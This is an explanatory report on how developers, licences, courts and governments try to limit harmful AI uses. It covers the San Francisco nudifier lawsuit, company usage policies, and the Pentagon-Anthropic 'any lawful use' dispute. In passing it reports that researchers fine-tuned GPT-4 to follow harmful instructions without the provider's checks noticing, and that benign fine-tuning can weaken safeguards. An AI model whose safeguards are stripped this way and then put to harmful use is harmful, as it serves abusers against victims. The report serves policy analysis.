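# Limiting harmful uses of AI when users and states do not share the developer's view of risk

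## How AI systems reach people and states their developers did not choose

Companies and research groups that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually publish use restrictions, which are rules about what people may not do with those systems. Legislatures can also put use restrictions in statutes, and states can agree on them in treaties. But most AI systems do not stay with their developers. Other firms modify them and sell products based on them, and governments buy or download them. Many of these later holders judge the risks differently from the developer or give them no thought. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about how to limit harmful uses under those conditions.

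### People v. Sol Ecom

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. It published the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine what the model produces, so that anyone could download and run it. According to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), most recent consumer hardware was powerful enough to run it.

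The download came with a licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), from CompVis, the Munich university group that worked on the model with Stability AI. This behavioural-use licence permits copying and modification but forbids certain uses, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the same restrictions. The forbidden uses include harassing or disparaging people, exploiting or harming minors, and spreading false content to hurt someone. A person who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate breaks at least one of these terms and probably several.

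People made such pictures anyway, and some built businesses on it. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) describes how people further trained copies of open image models until the models could replace the clothed body in a photograph with a naked one and keep the face. Website operators then offered the modified models through a simple page, where visitors uploaded a photograph, got a few images free and paid for the rest. The sites in the suit drew more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Deputy city attorney Karun Tilak told a press conference that Stable Diffusion was the model behind several of them (SFist, 2024). Newer versions had safeguards (technical measures against misuse), but the older ones were still easy to find.

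No developer went to court. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, noted that licences for open image models almost universally contain terms against such images, and that no private lawsuit had followed. Developers had suspended some accounts on their own platforms and gone no further. (The two scholars doubt that a court would enforce the licences at all.)

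In August 2024 David Chiu, the San Francisco City Attorney, sued the operators of 16 websites in *People v. Sol Ecom*. The suit relied on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, child pornography and unfair business practices, rather than on any licence. The named defendants were companies registered in Florida, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia, plus one Estonian resident. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2024) that Chiu faced "an uphill battle". She added that if the foreign owners ignored the suit, the city could win by default and obtain orders affecting domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors, which would close the sites without the owners appearing in court.

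Some registrars and registries were willing to help take sites down, and by June 2025 ten of the most-visited sites were offline or out of reach from California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One defendant, Briver LLC, accepted a permanent injunction and paid $100,000 in civil penalties. Mantzarlis, who interviewed City Attorney David Chiu in February 2026, gives the most recent count in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026). The office had served eight defendants and settled with two of them, expected default judgments against at least three more, and was still trying to serve another. Eleven of the original sites were down, "at least in California".

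After eighteen months of work by a public law office, the suit closed sites in only one American state. It did not affect the models, because an operator who loses a domain name still has the weights.

### From developer to user

The developer had wanted people to take the route that led to those websites, but for other purposes. Stability AI (2023) described this route to a committee of the US House of Representatives, explaining that open release lets other developers adapt the model and build applications through which users reach it.

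The developer trains the original model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes (trains further, usually on a much smaller set of data) or otherwise modifies a model that somebody else developed. The term is also commonly used for a firm that builds a product on the model without changing it. A deployer is the organisation or state that puts the system to work, such as Briver, a hospital or an interior ministry. The user types the request or uploads the photograph. One party can hold several of these roles. The woman in the photograph holds none of them, and she neither accepted any terms nor was consulted.

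There are too many downstream developers for a model's original developer to know them all. Williams and colleagues report over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and many appear to be modified versions of earlier models. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

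A developer's ability to monitor and stop uses of its model depends mostly on whose computers run it. A hosted model runs on the computers of a provider, often the developer itself, which can monitor, limit or end its use. Providers usually set rules for customers in an acceptable use policy, a published list of prohibited uses. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and change. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access between fully closed and fully open models, but the developer loses the most control when it releases the weights. A host can send a fix to every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies or make anyone install an update.

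| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone obtains the model | The provider can check the customer and refuse an account | Anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot call them back |
| A downstream developer modifies it | Training runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect the data and withdraw the result | Training runs elsewhere, and the developer hears of it only if someone publishes the result |
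| A deployer builds a service on it | The provider can monitor the traffic and close the account | The developer may notice a public website, and can then complain or sue |
| A user makes a request | The provider can log or block it, but may not know who the user is | Only the deployer can log or block it |
| The output spreads | The provider can close the account but cannot retrieve the output | The developer can do nothing directly |

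The Stable Diffusion licence shows how little control a developer keeps once people can download a model. CompVis reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise" and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But a copy on a private computer runs without any connection to CompVis, and people who wanted fake nudes had good reason to keep the old version. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a harmful modified model from their listings. Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual misuse, though a determined person can get a copy elsewhere.

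A provider may lack the skill or the will to use the powers in the middle column. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own interface to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and the company's checks did not detect this. Hosting also helps little once an output is in circulation. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024), San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney said that fake nudes carry no marks linking them to a website, so victims rarely learn which site made theirs.

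Hosting gives control to the host, who may not share the developer's view of risk. The websites in the Sol Ecom case were hosted services to their visitors. Briver could have blocked any photograph, but the City Attorney alleges that it did not use the available technology for detecting pictures of minors.

### Limits on use and limits on function

Developers and governments write two kinds of limits, which people often confuse. Limits on use prohibit certain purposes, such as mass surveillance or harassment. Limits on function restrict what the system may do without a person, such as selecting military targets without a human decision or acting unsupervised.

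The Stable Diffusion licence limits both use and function. Its ban on harassment is a limit on use, while its ban on fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights is a limit on function. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to assess claims. The office breaks the second term if the software cuts off payments by itself, but not if an official reads each file and actually makes the decision, even though the purpose is the same. Adding human review would not satisfy a ban on mass surveillance, because an agency that assigns a human analyst to every intercepted message is still conducting mass surveillance.

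Limits on purpose and limits on function are also hard to police for different reasons. A user's purpose is often not visible in the model's output. Henderson and Lemley ask how a developer could stop a model from writing a phishing email (a message that tricks the reader into, for example, giving up a password) when the text is identical to that of a harmless one. Compliance with a limit on function depends on how the deployer organises its own work. The provider of a hosted model may see every request and answer and still not know whether anybody reads an answer before it is acted on. An inspector could find out fairly easily if the deployer let them into its organisation.

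### Four kinds of actor

People and organisations may not share a developer's view of the risk for different reasons. They may intend the harm, think the use is legitimate, profit while others bear the risk, or never have considered the risk at all. A measure that works on some of them may therefore not work on others.

The City Attorney's complaint cites a Federal Bureau of Investigation warning about blackmailers who turn victims' social media pictures into sexual fakes and demand money. Blackmailers intend the harm, so no argument will dissuade them, and a licence term is unlikely to stop someone who is already committing extortion. Criminal penalties can deter some offenders, and making a tool harder or more expensive to get will deter others. But punishing users does not remove the tool. In southern Spain, a juvenile court gave 15 pupils a year's probation over fake nudes of girls at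 their school, yet the tool behind the images was still easily accessible online, according to ABC 17 News' *San Francisco goes after websites that make AI deepfake nudes*.

A police force might want a model to predict who will commit fraud. The Stable Diffusion licence explicitly forbids this, along with other uses in law enforcement, immigration and asylum processes. The police may see it as their duty, and their national law may well permit it. Argument might persuade them, especially with evidence that the predictions are wrong or fall unfairly on some group. A rule can also work if it comes from a court or legislature whose authority they accept, but a foreign software licence has much less influence. Raising the price would probably do the least to stop them, because a government that thinks a use is necessary will usually find the money.

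Apple and Google ban sexual content from their app stores. Yet in April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found apps that broke this rule in both stores by searching for words like "nudify" (Bloomberg Law, *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them*, 2026). In July Chiu sent the companies letters demanding that they remove 13 apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). He argued that the two companies had probably made millions from payments inside the apps (Engadget, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). Google said it had deleted hundreds of such apps, including the five Chiu had flagged. Apple said it had removed three and was in contact with the makers of four more.

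Neither company seems to want these apps, but when a reviewer misses one, the store still earns money and somebody else suffers for it. Both companies already agree that the apps should go, so further argument would not help. Fines, liability, or a rule backed by inspections would give them a reason to look harder.

Finally, some people have never considered the question. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A small firm that adapts a chatbot to its own customer records could weaken them without knowing. Telling the firm may be enough, particularly if someone also supplies a test it can run. A rule requiring such a test would also work, once the firm knew about the rule. A fine alone does little if the firm does not know it is creating a danger.

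These kinds overlap. Briver's sites asked users to confirm that they had consent but, the City Attorney alleges, accepted any picture, which suggests that Briver both knew of the harm and profited from it.

States vary in the same way, but they are harder to pressure. A bloc is a state, or a group of states with common rules, that decides together how people may use AI in its territory or how its own forces may use it. The European Union, with its shared AI Act, is one. San Francisco could sue Briver because a court had authority over the company. If a bloc decides that a form of surveillance is lawful, no court has such authority over it, and a developer in another country has only its contract, its ability to withhold the system, and whatever its own government will do. The bloc may think the surveillance is justified, may expect others to bear the harm, or may not have examined the risk.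 An outsider who assumes the wrong reason will probably choose the wrong remedy.

There are five competing views on how to limit harmful uses. Developers could set limits in their terms of use and cut off customers who break them. Elected governments could decide which uses are acceptable, with suppliers following the law and adding no restrictions of their own. Suppliers and states could keep the most capable systems away from users and blocs they do not trust. Developers could release models openly while society strengthens its defences against misuse. Or legislatures and treaties could ban particular uses outright, whoever supplies the system. The disagreement is largely about whether limits still work once someone else has the model, whether a supplier's refusal stops a use or only sends the customer to another supplier, and whether the states that deploy AI freely are actually indifferent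 to its risks.

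## The view that developers should set and enforce limits on use

Many AI companies already act on the view that whoever builds a system should decide what people may not do with it. They publish an acceptable use policy, make customers agree to it, look for breaches and close violators' accounts. They seldom defend this practice at length, but their policies and announcements contain the reasons for it.

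One argument for developer limits is that the developer knows more about the model than its customers do. The developer trained and tested the model, and if it also hosts the model, it can see how thousands of customers use it, while a hospital or ministry sees only its own use. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* (2026) lists identifying uses for which AI is "not yet ready, reliable enough" as part of the company's work with governments. The argument is strongest for faults in the model itself, because the developer knows much less about the customer's workplace.

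Developers can also act faster than legislators. Anthropic's first report on misuse, in March 2025, covered malware and cyber attacks, and by that summer the company had released tools that let its Claude models operate a computer and write software with little supervision. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section specifying which kinds of computer intrusion the company forbids, which took effect on 15 September, about six months after the report. In the United States, Congress was still "far from passing" any limits on military AI in April 2026, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

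Another argument for limits is that developers bear some responsibility for how their technology is used. "As a leader in AI, we feel a deep responsibility to get this right," Google wrote in *AI at Google: our principles* (2018). The company added that it would consider how closely it was involved, from supplying a general-purpose tool to adapting one for a customer or building something to order. On this view, a supplier always bears some responsibility for the harm, and it bears more the more it shaped the product for the harmful purpose.

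### What the companies prohibit

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter. All three companies forbid fraud, malware, harassment, the sexual exploitation of children and sexual images of people who did not consent. Their rules differ more on uses by states and political campaigns.

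| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans designing, making or testing weapons, and software for targeting or fire control | Bans developing, buying or using weapons | Has no clause on weapons as such |
| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without consent, including for predictive policing and battlefield management | Bans live biometric identification in public places, and predicting crime from profiling alone | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent |
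| Police and courts | Bans making or suggesting decisions, such as whom to arrest or how to sentence | Requires the company's approval for any law-enforcement use | Has no separate rule |
| Politics | Bans deception, such as fake candidates or automated calls that pass as human | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |
| Important decisions about individuals | Requires review by a qualified person, and tells customers to disclose the use of AI | Bans automation without human review | Bans harmful automated decisions without human supervision |

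A campaign office that asks for an honest leaflet breaks OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's. A detective who asks which suspect to arrest breaks Anthropic's rules outright, but under OpenAI's the police force could apply for approval, as long as officers still made the decision. The companies largely agree on limits on function, shown in the last row of the table. Anthropic's are the most detailed. In eleven fields, from medical advice to asylum claims, it requires customers to have the output reviewed by someone with the training to judge it and the authority to change it. Customers may skip the review when the answer wholly favours the person concerned, such as when an insurer pays a claim.

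Meta attaches its rules to models that people can download. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids violence, terrorism and the exploitation of children, among other things. The fullest comparison of Meta with its competitors is *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman 2024), published in April 2024. It examined the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. At that time, Meta's licence for Llama 2 explicitly prohibited weapons-related content but, unlike OpenAI's policy, allowed political campaigning.

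Klyman recorded every distinct kind of use that the 30 policies prohibited and found 127. Anthropic's policy prohibited 69 of them, OpenAI's prohibited 46, and the policy of Writer, a small American company, prohibited 14. Twenty-six developers explicitly prohibited disinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, but only seven mentioned weapons and only seven mentioned surveillance. These counts include only explicit prohibitions, so a general ban on illegal activity could cover some of the uses that a short policy doesn't name. Even so, weapons and surveillance, the uses that developers and governments disagree about most, were among those that the fewest developers explicitly prohibited.

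The published list also does not include all of a company's rules. Anthropic may agree different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners. Google allows exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites government agencies and researchers to write in about uses that its policy prohibits. There are sensible reasons for these arrangements; for example, a laboratory that defends against malware has to handle it.

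But Klyman pointed out in an online version of the same study that when contracts are private, the company and its clients know where a model is in use, while regulators and the public have only the policy to go by. For example, journalists had to sue to get the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies, as Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

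### How the rules reach a customer's customers

A business that builds a product on a hosted model accepts the developer's rules by contract. OpenAI's *Business terms* incorporate its usage policies, and its *Service terms* make the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's technical documentation. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) similarly required customers to ensure that their users did not put unfinished products to commercial use. Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits an input, including people who reach Claude through a cloud company, a reseller or a third-party app.

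Suppose a company builds a homework tutor on a hosted model, and a pupil uses it to write threats to a classmate. The pupil has probably never heard of the developer's policy. The developer may know only the tutoring company's account, so its practical remedy is to press that company to block the pupil. In its *Usage policies* (2023), OpenAI said it might first ask a customer to make "necessary changes" to a product, and it reserved suspension for repeated or serious violations. If the tutoring company does nothing, the developer can cut it off, but then every other pupil loses the tutor too. The threat of losing access gives businesses a strong motive to police their users, but the effect on other users makes it awkward to cut off a large customer.

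The chain between developer and user gets longer when a business sells access to the model itself. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required these intermediaries to get its approval first. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists this requirement alongside the approval rules for police and national-security work. A company that uses a model to run a feature of its app needs no approval. The distinction makes sense because an intermediary's customers can ask the model for anything, while users of a tutoring app, for example, can mostly ask only for tutoring.

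Until late 2022, OpenAI generally required developers to submit their applications for approval in advance. According to the company's changelog, it let developers go ahead without waiting for an answer in October of that year, then in November stopped requiring registration and turned to monitoring. Review in advance can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, but somebody has to read every application. Monitoring scales much better, but it can detect harmful use only after it has begun. OpenAI now requires approval for a few sensitive kinds of customer and monitors everybody else.

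### Detection, sanctions and disclosure

Enforcement on a hosted model usually starts with software. Anthropic runs safeguards that can block an answer as the model produces it, while a separate team looks for patterns of misuse. The company tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". For example, a security researcher testing her own firm's network may send requests that look just like an intruder's. Anthropic therefore lets such users apply for adjusted safeguards through two verification programmes, one for computer security and one for the life sciences.

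If Anthropic suspects a breach, it can warn the user, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. Google combines automated detection with human review, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users when it confirms a violation, and after repeated violations it can remove their access to its AI products or restrict their whole Google account. For someone who keeps years of email and photographs there, an account restriction is a heavier threat than losing a chatbot. Both Google and OpenAI hear appeals. Anthropic and OpenAI also report sexual material involving children to outside bodies, in OpenAI's case the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house.

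It is harder to find out how often developers take these measures. Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in 2023 for their Foundation Model Transparency Index. Klyman reports that all ten published their prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they did so. Companies now seem to describe their procedures more openly, judging by Google's promise of notice and appeal. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies and Google's page on enforcement contain no figures for warnings, closed accounts or successful appeals.

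Providers' reports on misuse partly fill this gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (March 2025) was the company's first, and the new rules on computer intrusion suggest that such reports can influence policy. The reports are evidence that a provider caught some misuse, but they cannot establish what share it caught, because a provider cannot count what it failed to notice. OpenAI's checks missed the harmful fine-tuning of GPT-4 that Williams and colleagues cite, and outsiders know this only because the people who did the fine-tuning were researchers who published the failure.

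A rise in account closures would be equally hard to interpret, since it could come from more misuse or better detection. A provider also can't see what people do after it bans them. Some presumably give up, while others may open an account with a competitor or download a model, and the first provider's figures would look the same either way. To find out whether the ban reduced harm, an investigator would need to follow the banned users or measure the harm directly, for instance by counting attacks. A single company's records aren't enough to do either.

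Stricter enforcement would also have drawbacks. Klyman notes that it may require closer monitoring of everyone's conversations and may lead models to refuse more harmless requests. It can also hinder people who test whether the safeguards work. According to Klyman, none of the seven major developers that Longpre and colleagues studied gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its policy, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection. OpenAI's current policy still prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids attempts to bypass its safeguards without its permission. Companies have reason to be wary, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher, but these rules let a company decide who may examine its own safeguards.

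### Behavioural-use licences

A developer that releases its model's weights cannot enforce limits by closing users' accounts, so it puts the limits in the licence. Contractor and colleagues proposed a general design for such licences in 2022, and a family of Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, follows it. The Stable Diffusion licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M*, belongs to this family. Two international research coalitions also used licences of this type, BigScience for the language model BLOOM and BigCode for the programming model StarCoder 2.

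The pass-on clause distinguishes these licences from an ordinary list of terms. Suppose a laboratory releases a model, a start-up fine-tunes it, and a police contractor that has never dealt with the laboratory obtains the start-up's version. Without a pass-on clause, the start-up could share its version without the laboratory's list of forbidden uses. With the clause, to share the model the start-up must impose the same list on the contractor, who must do the same with the next recipient. If the start-up leaves the list out, it has itself broken the licence, and the laboratory has a complaint against a party it can probably identify. "Copyleft" free-software licences work in much the same way, except that they pass on freedoms rather than prohibitions.

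Standard licences easily spread a developer's limits on use to other models. When Klyman wrote, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which includes Meta's list of prohibited uses. Llama users also agree not to "allow others to use" the model for prohibited purposes. Licence terms are more stable than a hosted provider's policy, because the provider can change its policy for all customers at once, while someone who downloaded a model normally keeps the terms that came with it.

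Enforcement is the weak point of these limits. When Klyman examined the use restrictions in RAIL licences, nobody had tested them in court, and he saw few people who would be paid to enforce them. He still expects the restrictions to have some effect, because most companies and individuals are not trying to do harm and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. That seems plausible for a bank with a legal department, but an unenforced rule does not help against the operators of the websites in *People v. Sol Ecom*.

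### The lack of a mandate

Some critics accept that developers can enforce limits but deny that developers should choose them. Klyman writes, "Developers alone decide what constitutes acceptable use." Those decisions affect hundreds of millions of people who did not elect the companies and cannot vote them out.

The rules also reflect the companies' own interests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. OpenAI says this is for safety, because a new model can acquire the capabilities of the old one without its safeguards. This is a real danger, but the rule also protects OpenAI from cheaper competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which reason mattered more. Other rules reflect the interests of a state. Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, prohibited content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state,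 in terms that directly parallel Chinese regulatory guidance. People who prefer developer-set limits because they distrust a government's judgement may therefore still get limits shaped by that government.

OpenAI concedes much of this criticism. It writes in its principles that it "is not elected" and that the question of how governments use AI should not be settled "by a small group of private actors". *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes OpenAI's role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On this view, a developer's limits fill a gap until lawmakers act. However, OpenAI keeps some limits that do not depend on new laws, such as its refusal to support mass domestic surveillance for any partner.

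A defender of developer limits could also answer that refusing to supply something is different from governing. A printer who turns down a pamphlet has not censored it, since the author can go to another printer. The strength of this answer depends on how many companies offer the same capability. If five do, one company's refusal imposes little on anyone and probably prevents little. If only one does, its refusal may prevent a great deal, but the company is then in effect making a rule for the whole country. The objection about mandate is therefore strongest where a developer's limits are most effective. Google seems to have noticed the difference in 2018, when it listed whether a technology was "unique or more generally available" among the factors it would consider.

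### Changes to the rules on military use

A company that can tighten its rules in six months can loosen them just as quickly. One of the 14 entries in OpenAI's changelog between February 2021 and October 2026 covers the best-known reversal in the field. OpenAI prohibited all military use until 10 January 2024, when it published a version of its rules without the ban. Its only explanation in the changelog was that it rewrote the rules "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

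OpenAI's general policy still forbids developing or using weapons. It also forbids national-security, intelligence and law-enforcement work without the company's approval. This clause has recently become stricter. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from October 2025 required approval for national security and intelligence work but did not mention the police in that clause. The July 2026 principles apply to approved partners and rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They do not rule out offensive military operations or help with choosing targets. They also do not require a person to approve each strike, provided that people have made informed decisions about the type of target, area, duration and other conditions under which a system may act.

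OpenAI defends its record by citing both continuity and changed circumstances. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes national-security decisions without appropriate human review. The principles acknowledge "an evolution in our approach", which the company attributes to changes in AI, in safeguards and in the threats that democracies face. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI may have kept its limit on automating these decisions while dropping a much broader limit on use. Even so, people who relied on the broader limit no longer have it.

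In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. It replaced the list on 4 February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred to a blog post that did not mention them.

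Google's post *Responsible AI* justifies the new principles on the grounds that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks companies could share, and that there was a global competition in which "democracies should lead". These reasons might justify working with the armed forces of democracies, but they do less to explain why Google needed to give up the list. Google's *AI Principles* still commit the company to appropriate human oversight, to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. An employee could have said that a weapons contract broke the old pledge. It is much harder to show that a contract's benefits do not outweigh its risks when the company judges both.

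In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified work for "all lawful use". It reportedly also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios. The agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that a spokesperson said Google remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

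More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter about the company's military work. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, called the deal's wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that powerful people and institutions failed to keep their ethical promises under pressure. He also recounts that Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's head, insisted the principles "haven't changed".

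Developers have also made some rules stricter, including those on computer intrusion and police work. But the two military reversals involved a customer with a great deal of money and political power, and neither required an outside body's consent. A developer can bind itself more tightly by writing a limit into the customer's contract, because then it cannot quietly drop the limit by editing a web page. OpenAI says it did this in its agreement with the Pentagon, with terms against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

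Contract terms work only if the customer agrees to them and someone can check whether the customer keeps them, however. OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in sensitive government settings, so the provider loses much of the advantage that hosting normally gives it. It then depends on inspectors, courts and legislators to notice a breach. A government may also refuse the terms, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

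## The view that governments, not suppliers, should decide which uses are allowed

Many officials accept that AI needs limits but deny that its suppliers should set them. In their view, a company may decide whether to sell to the state, but public officials should then decide how the state uses the product. They make this argument mostly about national security, where a government has to answer for the result.

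Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse to fund a programme, and a court can order an agency to stop. Outsiders have no such hold over an AI company's usage policy. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense, wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had granted part of this a day earlier, when he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War.)

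American forces must follow the Constitution, acts of Congress, the law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's directives. A supplier's ban adds little when a use is already illegal, so it matters mainly for lawful uses. In those cases, a private company is forbidding something that Congress could have forbidden but has not.

Finally, an armed force needs to know before an operation that its equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This uncertainty grows with the number of suppliers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set different limits. A commander whose software contains models from all three would have to know which model performs each task and which company's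 rules apply.

### The "any lawful use" clause

Hegseth made this view a purchasing rule on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, notes that Hegseth allowed 180 days for this and quotes Hegseth's reasoning that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

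Under such a clause, the customer may use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's policy forbids it. Suppose a supplier's policy forbids tracking people without their consent, and an intelligence office wants to follow a suspected arms dealer. The clause lets the office proceed on its own lawyers' opinion that the tracking is legal, instead of having to get an exception from the supplier. A supplier that reads the law differently cannot block the tracking, and will probably never hear about it if the work is classified.

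The clause gives the customer permission, but the model may still refuse a lawful request because its developer trained it to. Suppliers settle that point separately, so Google's and OpenAI's agreements with the Pentagon could differ on who controls the safety settings.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its ordinary customers, which allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Both bans were in force in July 2025, when the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

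That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.

Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. A developer is well placed to judge a model's reliability, and a better model could change that judgment. Amodei similarly warned that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law "was not written to address". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

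A more capable model would make the worry about surveillance worse. That worry rests on a judgement about how a state should treat its citizens, and an AI company has no special expertise in that. The complaint that nobody elected Anthropic is therefore much stronger against the surveillance exception than against the weapons exception.

### The refusal and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

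Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the department exclude it on security grounds. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company, and that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

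The formal designation followed on 3 March, in two letters citing different statutes, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. One was section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems. The other was section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

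Negotiations continued meanwhile. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary handling them, sent Amodei a revised draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in the memorandum, Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The two sides did not reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each statute.

### Two courts, two answers

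On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she struck most of them down. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found the motive in the government's own words, because Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" in his post and Michael had written in his memorandum that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had helped raise the risk. The department could find no record of a supply chain concern about Anthropic from before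 the dispute became public.

The government replied that it would have acted on the refusal even if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin didn't accept this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. The government had also told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. On that reasoning, signing the clause would not have removed the risk.

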